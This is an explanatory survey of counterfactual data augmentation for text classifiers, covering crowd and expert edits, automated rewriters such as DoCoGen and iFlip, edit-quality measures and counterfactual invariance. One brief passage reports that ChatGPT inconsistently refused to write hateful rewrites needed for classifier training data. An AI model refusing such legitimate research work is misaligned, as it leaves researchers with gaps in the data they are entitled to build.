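Despite these flaws, the edits helped the classifiers of the time. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads text in both directions, on 1,707 original reviews. It scored 79.3% on original reviews but 55.7% on revised ones. After training on both original and revised reviews, it scored 81.7% on originals (81.5% in the paper's results table) and 92.0% on revisions. Training on twice as many original reviews instead raised its score on revisions to only 59.6%, so the improvement didn't come just from more data.

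Improving on texts that no worker had edited is a harder test for the classifiers. The table shows accuracy on three outside sources for classifiers trained on about 3,400 film reviews. In each cell, the first figure is for training on original reviews only, and the second is for training on an equal mix of original and revised reviews. ELMo, like BERT, is a 2018 language model pretrained on large amounts of other text.

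| Classifier | Amazon product reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9% → 82.7% | 55.3% → 68.7% | 78.0% → 86.2% |
| ELMo | 79.1% → 78.4% | 69.5% → 70.0% | 82.0% → 87.2% |
| BERT | 80.0% → 85.1% | 79.3% → 82.9% | 85.3% → 89.4% |

Only ELMo on Amazon reviews got worse. The Bi-LSTM gained most, perhaps because it learned every word from a few thousand reviews and easily picked up chance patterns in them. BERT gained about 4 to 5 points. All these models are far smaller than current ones, and later studies did not always reproduce the gains.

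In NLI, BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original pairs and 44.6% on pairs with a revised premise. When it was trained on the same number of pairs, most of them edited, its accuracy fell to 73.5% on original pairs but rose to 64.6% on pairs with a revised premise.

Kaushik and colleagues also worried that a classifier might learn to recognize edited reviews and treat them as a separate kind of text. They trained BERT to tell original from revised reviews, and it was correct 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

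This doesn't by itself prove that the workers made off-target changes. Even a perfect edit can create an unusual combination, such as praise for a film whose plot most reviewers would dislike, and BERT could use that combination as a clue. But two simpler classifiers, which weigh each word separately and so can't detect such combinations, scored 67.4% and 69.2%. Some individual words must therefore have been more common in one set than in the other. Positive and negative reviews were equally common in both sets, so the workers' own preferences in wording are a more likely explanation than the reversed verdicts.

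In another experiment, the researchers deleted from the original reviews every passage that a worker had changed, and trained classifiers on the rest. The Bi-LSTM still identified the verdict in 60.2% of complete original reviews, so the remaining text contained clues to the original verdict even though it fits either one. Some clues were spurious, such as the genre. Others may have been real effects of the reviewer's opinion that a minimal edit left in place. BERT did no better than guessing, so the clues were either weak or hard for it to learn from so few reviews.

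### Checking more than the label

Researchers can check some of what an edit should leave unchanged. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to edit restaurant reviews by changing one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. The worker had to make that aspect positive, negative or absent, and write the review that would have resulted if the rest of the visit had been the same.

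In a simplified example, a worker edits the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The worker can make the opinion of the food negative by writing "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter," or remove the opinion by deleting the mention of lobster. Both edits should leave the comments on the decor and the waiter unchanged.

Five other workers then labeled all four aspects of every text, including those the editor was supposed to leave alone. Their labels could show whether an edit about food had also made the service sound better. The project expanded 2,299 original reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. In 99% of the edits, most labelers agreed that the chosen aspect had the intended value.

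The 99% figure measures success on the chosen aspect, and Abraham and colleagues don't give an equivalent figure for the other three. But their labels let researchers select pairs of texts that differ in only one aspect, which Kaushik and colleagues' checks did not. The labels don't cover changes outside the four aspects, such as in length or tone.

Those other changes could be large. The researchers measured the distance between each edit and its original on a scale where 0 means the texts are identical. The distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77, and the many edits in the second cluster rewrote most of the review. Some goals require a large change. If the original never mentions noise, an editor who has to make the review negative about noise must add something, and one new sentence is a big change in a short review.

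Since 2025, several studies have had language models write the edits and people judge them. The questions that they put to those people vary widely:

- Ravuru and Srivastava asked one reviewer to check 100 edits both for the label, which should have stayed the same, and for the pattern that the edit should have removed. The label was right in 94 and the pattern was gone in 98. The label errors were subtle, such as an entailment that had drifted towards neutral.
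- For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), people judged edits that were meant to make a research paper's reasoning unsound. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.57 on whether an edit was minimal but only 0.20 on whether it was correct. Some disagreed about the inserted word "significant", which may or may not be a claim about statistics.
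- For *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), annotators compared rewritten financial texts with detailed rules for each type of change, and agreement was consistently high. In a spot check of rewrites that reversed the direction of a claim, a financial expert passed 53 of 55.
- For *iFlip* (2026), three people rated ten edited news texts on qualities such as how realistic they were. None of the questions asked whether the rest of the text had stayed the same.

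The contrast between the research papers and the financial texts suggests that people agree more when the rules are specific, but the evidence is weak because the texts and tasks also differed. Still, the 0.57 for minimality indicates that people can judge unnecessary changes with moderate consistency when asked.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares the places a language model changed with the passages people marked as evidence for the label. The same comparison could show whether two crowd workers who edited different words both edited relevant ones.

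### Edits by experts

Choosing better editors is another possible remedy. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the people who created a dataset also write its edits. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test example, most with a different correct label. Gardner and colleagues argue that a dataset's creators know best which abilities it should test, and that this knowledge is hard to convey to crowd workers in short instructions.

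Human editors wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, usually in one to three minutes per edit. Edits for grammatical analysis took 10 to 15 minutes each. In one sentence, the editors changed "demanded talks with local US commanders" to "demanded talks with great urgency", so that the "with" phrase describes the demanding instead of the talks. Few sentences allowed such a change, and the editors spent much of their time looking for ones that did.

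For sentiment analysis, three people edited 588 of the same film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers had revised. The edited reviews had to be factually consistent as well as coherent. Writing and checking them took about 70 hours in total, or roughly seven minutes per review, whereas the crowd workers' five minutes covered only the writing.

A good revision may need very few changes, as one expert edit shows. A reviewer had high hopes for a film despite a bad newspaper review, was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". The editor changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". The editor was right to keep the bad newspaper review, because one viewer's opinion can't change what a newspaper printed.

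In another, less careful edit, the original praises a collection of short films as "rich", and the expert's version calls it "low budgeted". The new phrase describes what the films cost, which doesn't depend on whether the reviewer liked them. Even experts who had set themselves a rule about factual consistency could overlook such a change.

The expert edits were harder for BERT classifiers than the crowd workers' edits. In Gardner and colleagues' study, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the expert edits. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, another BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the originals to 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits.

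Mislabeled edits would also lower a classifier's score, so Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on reviews that a colleague had edited. They labeled 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edits correctly, so labeling errors are an unlikely explanation for lower classifier scores. The experts probably left fewer obvious clues. In some other tasks, people did find the edits harder, and human scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4% on questions about which person or thing a passage refers to.

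All of these edits were written for testing. The results suggest that experts write more demanding examples, but they don't show that a classifier trained on expert edits would be more robust than one trained on the same number of crowd edits.

### Turning a book review into a restaurant review

An editor's skill helps less when the edit changes the topic of the text. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review, which is hard even for experts.

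| Book review | Restaurant review | What the editor had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overpriced at $30. | Overpriced at $30 a head. | Use a direct counterpart, though $30 may be cheap for dinner |
| It arrived two weeks late, and the seller ignored my emails. | Our food arrived an hour late, and the waiter ignored us. | Use a counterpart and decide which delay is equally annoying |
| The plot is predictable. | The menu is predictable. | Keep the adjective and find something else for it to describe |
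| The heroine never comes to life. | The soup tastes of nothing. | Invent a complaint |
| I gave up after three chapters. | We left before dessert. | Find an action that shows similar disappointment |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | Copy the rating |

An editor who turns a negative review of a story into a restaurant review can keep the comments on price and service and mainly has to adjust the amounts. The complaints about the plot and the heroine have no counterpart. Calling the menu "predictable" would keep the original word but weaken the criticism, since regular customers may like a menu that never changes. Deleting both complaints would shorten the review and leave its low rating less well supported. Replacing them with complaints about the food would keep the length and severity but would require the editor to make up facts.

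The *CEBaB* workers had an easier job than an editor turning a book review into a restaurant review. They could imagine the same diner at the same restaurant on the same evening, with only the food or the service different. The book reviewer may never have gone to a restaurant, and nothing in the review indicates which restaurant it would have been or what was wrong with the food.

Whether invented details matter depends on what the examples are for. If the goal is a sentiment classifier that works on any product, they do little harm as long as readers agree that the new review deserves one star. But if most editors write about tasteless soup instead of a weak plot, the classifier may learn to treat any mention of soup as a complaint.

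The instructions for this edit can't just be to keep everything else the same. They could require the editor to keep the rating, the number and order of complaints, and the approximate length, while varying the invented details. The editor would then be writing a new restaurant review to a template, keeping little of the original except its rating and structure.

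## How automated rewriters carry out the edits

Automated rewriters do the same task as the crowd workers, whether they swap words from a list or rewrite the whole text from an instruction. More flexible programs can repair more side effects of an edit, but they can also make more unintended changes.

### Keyword replacement

A keyword program replaces each listed word with its partner and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so its errors are easy to trace. The list might contain only pronouns, for example.

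| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Seed example | Mr. Bell said his wife had driven him home. |
| Output of the program | Mr. Bell said her wife had driven her home. |
| Intended edit | Ms. Bell said her wife had driven her home. |

The list lacks "Mr.", so the title contradicts the new pronouns. Adding titles would fix this sentence, but first names, "father", "actress" and "bearded" raise the same problem. Adding "wife" and "husband" would create a different problem. A word list doesn't record which person each word describes, so the program would also change the gender of Bell's spouse.

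Some words also have more than one possible replacement. "Her doctor called her" should become "His doctor called him", but a program that always replaces "her" with "his" produces "His doctor called his". A program needs to identify each word's grammatical role to choose the right replacement.

Opinions are harder to cover with a list, because almost any word can express one. *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes choosing words from dictionaries as inaccurate and hard to generalize. A list made for film reviews might contain "dull" and "gripping" but miss a complaint like "I checked the time twice".

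### Masking words and filling the gaps

A program can also learn from data which words to replace. DoCoGen (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2022) moves a text from one domain to another while keeping its label. A domain is a subject area, such as kitchen appliances or airlines. The program needs texts from several domains, but not sentiment labels or human-written example edits.

DoCoGen first deletes, or masks, the words that tie the text to its original domain. For each word w, it estimates P(D | w), the probability that a text containing w comes from domain D. It then calculates how closely the word is tied to that domain:

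ρ(w, D) = P(D | w) · (1 − H(D | w) / log N)

N is the number of domains. H is the entropy of the domain given the word, which is 0 if the word occurs in only one domain and log N if it is equally common in all of them. The masking score compares the original domain D with the destination D′:

m(w, D, D′) = ρ(w, D) − ρ(w, D′)

The following invented words come from a kitchen review on its way to electronics. The data cover four domains: kitchen, electronics, airlines and DVDs.

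| Word | Where it is equally common | Tie to kitchen | Tie to electronics | Masking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven | Kitchen only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tray | Kitchen and airlines | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| plug | Kitchen and electronics | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| poor | All four domains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Calderon and colleagues' example, which uses a threshold of 0.08, the program masks "oven" and "tray" but keeps "plug" and "poor". It then scores two- and three-word phrases the same way.

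A small pretrained language model, T5, fills the gaps. It receives the masked text and a list of numbers that represents a domain. During training, it learns to restore masked texts when given the numbers for their own domain. To make an edit, the program supplies the numbers for the destination domain instead. An optional filter discards the result if a classifier assigns it to the wrong domain, if it has fewer than four words, or if it shares less than 25% of its words with the original.

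In one of Calderon and colleagues' examples, a program rewrites a negative review of a kitchen knife as a negative review of an iPod. It keeps the complaint about quality control, but replaces praise for the knife as solid with praise for the iPod as easy to use. Like the human editor who turns a book review into a restaurant review, the program has to make up facts.

A technical example turned out worse. The original recommends electronic components for low-voltage loads, while the version rewritten for a statistics forum recommends "a linear, logistic or a t-test" for small values of n, which is useless advice. The edit may still be a valid training example, because the intended task was to recognize what a speaker is trying to do, and the text looks like an attempt to answer a question.

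Calderon and colleagues had five near-native English speakers rate 60 edited reviews. On average, the raters judged 93% to be about the right domain and gave 80% the intended sentiment label. They gave the original label to only 88% of the unedited reviews, so editing seems to have lowered agreement with the label by about 8 percentage points. They rated the edits 4.0 out of 5 for grammar and logic, against 4.7 for the originals. Calderon and colleagues did not ask them whether details unrelated to the domain had stayed the same.

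The edits were meant to help when labeled data are scarce. The researchers trained a T5 sentiment classifier on 100 labeled reviews from one domain, plus 16 edits of each review, and tested it on another domain. The table shows average accuracy when the rewriter had seen unlabeled texts from the test domain and when the test domain was entirely new.

| Added to the 100 reviews | Test domain seen without labels | New test domain |
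|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Copies with random words masked and refilled | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| Copies with random words masked and refilled for another domain | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| DoCoGen edits, filtered | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Similar real reviews from the test domain, with the same labels | 86.6% | 85.8% |

Choosing which words to mask accounted for most of the improvement in the first situation. In the second, random masking achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the gain came from adding varied text rather than from changing the domain accurately. The benefit also disappeared once a classifier trained without the edited examples reached about 85% accuracy. This limits how far the 2022 results apply to current classifiers, which often start above that level.

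### Prompted language models and the usual measures

A prompted language model receives the seed example, the desired label and an instruction to change as little as possible, and it returns a complete new text. It needs no word counts or special training. Because it rewrites the whole text, it can correct a title or remove a mention of a walkout that no longer fits, but it can also change any other part.

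Researchers usually evaluate the results with three measures:

- **Label flip rate**, introduced earlier, shows how often the label changed.
- **Edit distance** is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. Some researchers instead represent both texts as lists of numbers and measure their similarity, where 1 is the maximum.
- **Perplexity** measures how predictable a language model finds the text, and serves as an estimate of fluency. Lower is better.

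For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4.

Consider three edits meant to make this invented review positive: "A dull thriller set in Boston with a cast of unknowns."

| Edited text | Positive? | Edit distance | Off-target change |
|---|---|---|---|
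| A truly gripping thriller set in Boston with a cast of unknowns. | Yes | 2 | None |
| A gripping thriller set in London with a cast of unknowns. | Yes | 2 | The setting |
| A slow thriller set in Boston with a cast of unknowns. | No | 1 | None |

The label flip rate is 2/3 (67%), and the average edit distance is about 1.7. The first two edits score the same on both measures, although one of them changed the city where the film is set. Perplexity is unlikely to separate them either, since "London" is as ordinary a setting as "Boston". All three measures can look good even when an edit makes an unrequested factual change.

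The flip rate also hides borderline cases. In their study of judge models, Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose the most appropriate label when a text fitted several. An edit that only partly changes the text's meaning can then count as a success.

### Machine edits compared with human ones

Sen and colleagues compared the output of three programs with the human edits of sexist posts described earlier and with expert edits of hate speech. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to make particular kinds of edits, such as adding a negation. Flan-T5 and ChatGPT received instructions to reverse the label. All three date from 2023 or earlier.

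| Editor | Edit distance, sexism | Edit distance, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.42 | 6.68 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Polyjuice | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT | 11.64 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the sexist posts, Flan-T5 changed about as many words as people did, but often the wrong ones. For example, it turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing. The edit is short and fluent, but the result is still a generalization about the sexes. ChatGPT made much larger changes. It rewrote a post expressing dislike of female engineering teachers so that it expressed no preference between female and male ones, which removed the sexism.

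Two of the researchers then labeled 100 edits from each program for each task, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. Their totals imply a combined failure rate for Polyjuice and Flan-T5 of about 79% on sexism and 84% on hate speech. Polyjuice's developers never promised that its edits would change the label, so its failures are stronger evidence against using it without checks than against the program itself.

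ChatGPT's edits were still useful as training data. Sen and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on posts from other sources. For hate speech, human edits helped most, and ChatGPT's helped almost as much. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

This is surprising, because half of the hate speech training data consisted of edits. If 42% of ChatGPT's edits were mislabeled, about 21% of all the training labels were wrong. Perhaps the classifier could tolerate that much error, or perhaps the two researchers judged hatefulness more broadly than the original annotators did. Either way, a classifier's improvement doesn't prove that the edits were correct.

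ChatGPT also sometimes refused to write hateful text and sometimes complied with the same prompt. The refusals left few gaps in the final data, which include hateful versions of 5,679 of the 5,759 harmless posts. A model that refuses more often would leave more seed examples without rewrites, probably including the most offensive ones.

### Using a classifier to choose and score edits

Zhang and colleagues' method combines masking with a large language model. It works on NLI pairs and edits only the premise:

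1. Train a RoBERTa classifier on the original data, and use its attention weights to pick the three phrases in the premise that seem to matter most for the label.
2. Mask one phrase at a time, and have a language model write several replacements that should produce the new label.
3. Score each edit by how much it raises the classifier's probability for that label.
4. For each phrase, pair the highest-scoring edit with a random one that scored below 0.7, and train the language model to prefer the better edit.
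5. Write new edits with the improved model, keep those that score above 0.7, and retrain the classifier on them and the original data. The edits receive less weight.

The language models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. On a set of ambiguous NLI examples, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 58.3 without added data. It rose to 61.4 with edits from the smaller model and 64.9 with edits from the larger one. With Kaushik and colleagues' human edits, it was 61.3. The human editors revised a different selection of pairs, so the comparison also reflects which texts each method edited and how many.

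The scoring step relies on the classifier that the edits are supposed to correct, so it can discard the examples that would improve the classifier most and keep ones that fool it. Suppose the classifier recognizes contradictions mainly by the word "not". A correct contradiction without "not" might raise the predicted probability of contradiction only from 0.05 to 0.40, a score of 0.35, and the method would discard it. An edit that inserts "not" without creating a contradiction might score 0.80 and be kept.

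A wrong label can easily get through, as Zhang and colleagues' own example shows. In the premise, a man is talking to a woman, and in the hypothesis, they are discussing something, so the label is entailment. Zhang and colleagues change "talking to" to "walking with" and label the new pair a contradiction. But people can talk while they walk, so "neutral" fits better.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, found that language models did well at writing counterfactuals for most language-understanding tasks but struggled with relation extraction, the task of identifying how the people, places or organizations in a text are related. They attribute this partly to the models' limited skill at relation extraction and partly to constraints on the entities. To change "was born in" to "works for", for example, an editor must usually replace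 a city with an employer and make the rest of the sentence fit.

### Retrying until the prediction changes

A single prompt often fails to produce the intended change. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduces iFlip, in which a language model edits the text and a separate classifier predicts the label of the edited text. If the prediction matches the target, the program stops. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and revises its edit, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words that influenced the prediction, or the language model's own written criticism.

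The table shows results for LLaMA 3.3 70B, the largest of the three open models tested, with BERT as the classifier. In each cell, the first figure is for a single direct prompt and the second is for iFlip with written criticism.

| Task | Label flip rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% → 99.6% | 0.87 → 0.90 |
| News topics | 41.6% → 90.0% | 0.71 → 0.53 |
| NLI, editing the premise | 40.2% → 56.6% | 0.90 → 0.82 |
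| NLI, editing the hypothesis | 53.4% → 68.0% | 0.93 → 0.86 |

Film reviews were easy to flip even with a single prompt. For news, iFlip more than doubled the flip rate, but its edits resembled the originals much less. Changing an article's topic from sports to business requires replacing most of the content, so part of the lost similarity is unavoidable.

Most of the gain seems to come from checking and retrying rather than from the content of the feedback. With OLMo2-7B, the smallest of the models, a direct prompt flipped 40% of predictions on average across the four tests. Retrying without feedback flipped 75%, retrying with written criticism flipped 78%, and retrying with feedback that pointed to randomly chosen words flipped 80%.

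Wang and colleagues also inspected cases in which the simpler methods had failed, and found two recurring problems:

- The rewriter changed only some mentions of an entity. In an invented case, it might replace a football club with a bank in an article's headline but leave the club's name in the description, so the article would still look like sports news.
- The edit didn't fit its context, for instance because the bank now "scored in the final minute".

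They report that iFlip corrects many such errors through revision, but don't count how often either problem occurred. In the small study of ten news texts mentioned earlier, iFlip's edits averaged 4.8 out of 6 for being realistic and practical, compared with 3.4 for direct prompting.

iFlip stops when the classifier's prediction changes, whether or not the correct label has. Retrying makes such false successes more likely. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier without really changing the label, and that attempts are independent. If every honest attempt also fails, the chance of at least one false success in ten rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The program stops at that success and has no way of noticing the error.

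Whether iFlip's edits work as training data therefore depends on how well the classifier's predictions track the true labels. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding edits from OLMo2-7B to the training data of a new classifier:

| Added edits | Film reviews | News topics | NLI, edited premises | NLI, edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 66.9% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| iFlip, written criticism | 90.7% | 81.8% | 40.4% | 37.5% |
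| iFlip, best variant for the task | 93.1% | 81.8% | 40.4% | 44.1% |
| Human edits | 92.7% | Not available | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The film and news edits were about as useful as one could hope, but the NLI classifier got worse with premise edits from every version of iFlip and improved with hypothesis edits from only one. Wrong labels are a likely cause, because a small change to an NLI sentence can easily turn an entailment into a neutral pair instead of a contradiction. The accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

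Even for film reviews, a higher flip rate didn't guarantee better training data. Rewriting with written criticism flipped 98.4% of the reviews, and rewriting with lists of influential words chosen by a method called SHAP flipped 96.8%. But on reviews that people had edited, the classifier trained on the criticism-based rewrites scored 72.0%, while the one trained on the SHAP-based rewrites scored 90.3%.

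### Valid edits or minimal ones

Edits tend to change the outcome reliably only when they are large. To measure this trade-off between reliability and edit size exactly, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used short descriptions made from tables of data instead of ordinary prose. For example, a language model read a person's age and education and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. It then had to edit the description to reverse its prediction. An edit was valid if the model gave the opposite prediction when asked again in a new conversation.

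The tables contained every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. The researchers collected the model's prediction for each one and so knew the smallest change that would have worked. For an original z, an edit z′ and the nearest successful alternative z*, they calculated the excess distance:

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest difference possible in the table.

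When asked only for a different outcome, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks but overshot by 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked for the smallest possible change, it succeeded only about 40% of the time, and its successful edits overshot by 0.02 or less. Across all seven models, the success rate for income fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest successful edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

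Unclear wording doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers tried 20 versions of each instruction with Llama 3.3 70B, and none led to edits that were both valid and minimal. The model also wasn't simply inconsistent, since 91.4% of its failed edits in the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction question.

Mayne and colleagues' task is harder in one way than writing training data, because the model must predict its own future answers. A label-flipping edit only has to convince readers that the label has changed, and a model may predict readers' judgments better than its own. Still, higher flip rates also came with larger changes to the text in the other comparisons. ChatGPT changed far more words than Polyjuice and flipped far more labels, although it was also a better model, and iFlip's higher flip rates on news and NLI came with lower similarity to the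 original text.

The newest systems in Mayne and colleagues' tests were o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all released in early 2025. The 2026 iFlip tests used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Current frontier models may do considerably better, but Mayne and colleagues found that more capable models had no clear advantage. Researchers would need to test current models before applying these failure rates to them or assuming that the problem has gone away.

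### Why rewriters change more than the instruction asks

Feder and colleagues explain that better fluency alone won't prevent off-target changes. A rewriter that learns to produce fluent text with a given attribute learns what usually appears with that attribute, but not which factors cause which. It therefore can't separate the effects of an edit from features that merely tend to occur with the attribute.

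Suppose a rewriter must change a film's genre Z to horror and keep the verdict Y. A program trained to write typical horror reviews has learned this distribution of texts X:

p(X | horror) = Σ p(X | horror, Y = y) · p(Y = y | horror)

The last factor is the problem because it describes how often horror reviews are positive or negative in the training data, whereas the edit should use the seed example's verdict.

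Suppose that 80% of the horror reviews in the training data are negative, and that a masking program converts 100 positive romance reviews into horror reviews. In 25 of them, the only praise is the word "heartwarming", which the program masks because it is typical of romance. If the program's replacements are negative as often as the horror reviews are, about 20 of the 25 will become negative but keep their positive label, and the other five will be labeled correctly only by chance.

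A prompted language model has an advantage because it can read "heartwarming" and look for praise that suits a horror film. But it may fall back on typical combinations when an instruction leaves room for choice. When Mayne and colleagues asked o3 to change a house's features so that o3 would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers had the maximum area and the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. Increasing one value might have been enough, but expensive houses tend to be large in every respect.

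Human editors have similar habits. According to Sen and colleagues, editors often turn a harmless post into a hateful one by adding a word for a social group, which strengthens the association between such groups and hate speech. A person who notices the pattern can avoid it or write an instruction against it. Someone prompting a language model can likewise tell it to keep the verdict or leave the number of bathrooms unchanged, but only if they have thought of that factor in advance.

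## What robustness exact counterfactuals would guarantee, and how guessing weakens it

If an editor made no off-target changes and always knew what the original author would have written, a classifier trained on that editor's work would have some provable advantages, but only under certain conditions. Real editors have to guess part of what the author would have written, which weakens the guarantee.

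### Counterfactual invariance

Researchers write label-preserving edits so that a classifier will ignore some factor Z, such as the hospital that produced a medical record. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this aim a precise definition. Let X(z) be the text that would have resulted if Z had had the value z and all else had stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

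f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

The equation has to hold for each individual text, not just on average. A classifier fails if switching from one hospital's writing style to the other's changes its answer about a particular patient, even if it diagnoses the same number of patients under both styles.

"All else" refers to the other causes of the text, so X(z) includes any consequences of Z. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a classifier predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and Z is the review's sentiment. A very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review than the same person would have written if they had disliked the product. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment therefore can't use that extra detail, even though readers find it helpful.

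The definition therefore matches total-effect edits. Direct-effect edits would replace "great" with "bad" and keep the detail, so they would train a different invariance. As with the recommendation letters, a model can ignore a factor's direct effect and still respond to its total effect.

### When invariance makes a classifier robust

An invented example shows what invariance can achieve. Two hospitals supply equal numbers of patient records. In the training data, 80% of hospital A's patients and 20% of hospital B's have a certain condition, so half of all the patients have it. Later, the hospitals swap specialisms and the percentages reverse.

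| Classifier | Patients it classifies correctly | Accuracy before the exchange | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores writing style | 85% of sick and healthy patients at both hospitals | 85% | 85% |
| Uses writing style | At A, 95% of sick and 65% of healthy patients; at B, 65% of sick and 95% of healthy patients | 89% | 71% |

The classifier that uses writing style does better on the training data, so it would also score higher on an ordinary test. Its accuracy at hospital A is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89% before the exchange and 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71% after it.

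*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing this kind of robustness, includes a short derivation of why the other classifier is unaffected. If the prediction doesn't depend on the hospital once the true label is known, the overall chance of predicting ŷ is

P(f(X) = ŷ) = Σ P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) · P(Y = y)

The sum runs over the possible labels y. The hospital doesn't appear in the formula, so changing how often each hospital sees the condition has no effect as long as the overall frequency P(Y) stays the same.

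Veitch and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider new data in which all the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label are the same as before, and only the non-causal link between Z and Y has changed. Such a link can arise in two ways:

- **Confounding** means that Z and Y share a cause. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and also more generous with "helpful" votes.
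- **Selection** means that Z and Y affect which texts enter the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will predict a good rating.

Their result concerns the invariant predictor with the lowest error on the training data. They prove that it also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor on the new data if one of these descriptions applies:

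- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the link comes only from selection, and the link is purely spurious. "Purely spurious" means that Z and the part of the text unaffected by Z contain everything the text can reveal about the label.
- The text causes the label, the link comes only from confounding and is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label is simply added to the effect of the text. Without this last condition, the same words could have a different relationship to the label in each dataset.

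The best invariant predictor can perform worse than a predictor that doesn't have to be invariant. For example, if detailed reviews are more helpful everywhere, a classifier that has to ignore detail loses useful information. Veitch and colleagues show that invariance gives the best possible worst-case performance when the link between Z and the label is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

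In their 2023 work on clinical notes, Feder and colleagues connect this kind of guarantee to data augmentation. Suppose that there are N patients and K caregivers, and that xᵢ(c) is the note that caregiver c would have written about patient i. A classifier h then minimizes its average error over every version of every note:

(1 / NK) · Σ loss(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

Each patient's label now appears once with every caregiver's style, so style no longer predicts the condition. Given exact counterfactual notes and unlimited data, the classifier that makes the fewest errors is equally accurate however caregivers and conditions are related, and no other classifier has better worst-case accuracy across those relationships.

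The result assumes that caregivers affect only the style of a note and that the rest of the note contains all the relevant information. It also assumes that each caregiver's style stays the same, so it wouldn't cover a hospital that introduced a new template. Augmentation can still help when the edited notes are imperfect. Feder and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the classifier's error, and this limit falls as the edited notes become statistically more similar to real ones.

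### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

Checking invariance directly requires both versions of a text. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out which statistical patterns, which they call signatures, an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data where Z is recorded.

| Causal direction | Link between Z and Y | Signature of an invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
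| Text causes label | Confounding without selection | f(X) is independent of Z |
| Text causes label | Selection without confounding, purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

In the hospital example, the diagnosis influences the note. The classifier that ignores writing style predicts the condition for 71% of hospital A's patients and 29% of hospital B's, because A has more patients with the condition. Its predictions therefore depend on the hospital overall, but at both hospitals it is right for 85% of patients with the condition and 85% of healthy patients. Requiring it to predict the condition equally often at A and B would make it less accurate.

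In content moderation, the text causes the label. If confounding is the only non-causal link between Z and the label, an invariant classifier should flag the same share of comments for every value of Z.

Using the wrong signature can make a model less robust. In a 2021 experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to identify clothing products from Amazon reviews and penalized it for violating one signature or the other. The product category influences the text, so the predictions should be independent of sentiment given the category. Penalizing violations of this signature made BERT less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, but penalizing violations of the other made it more sensitive.

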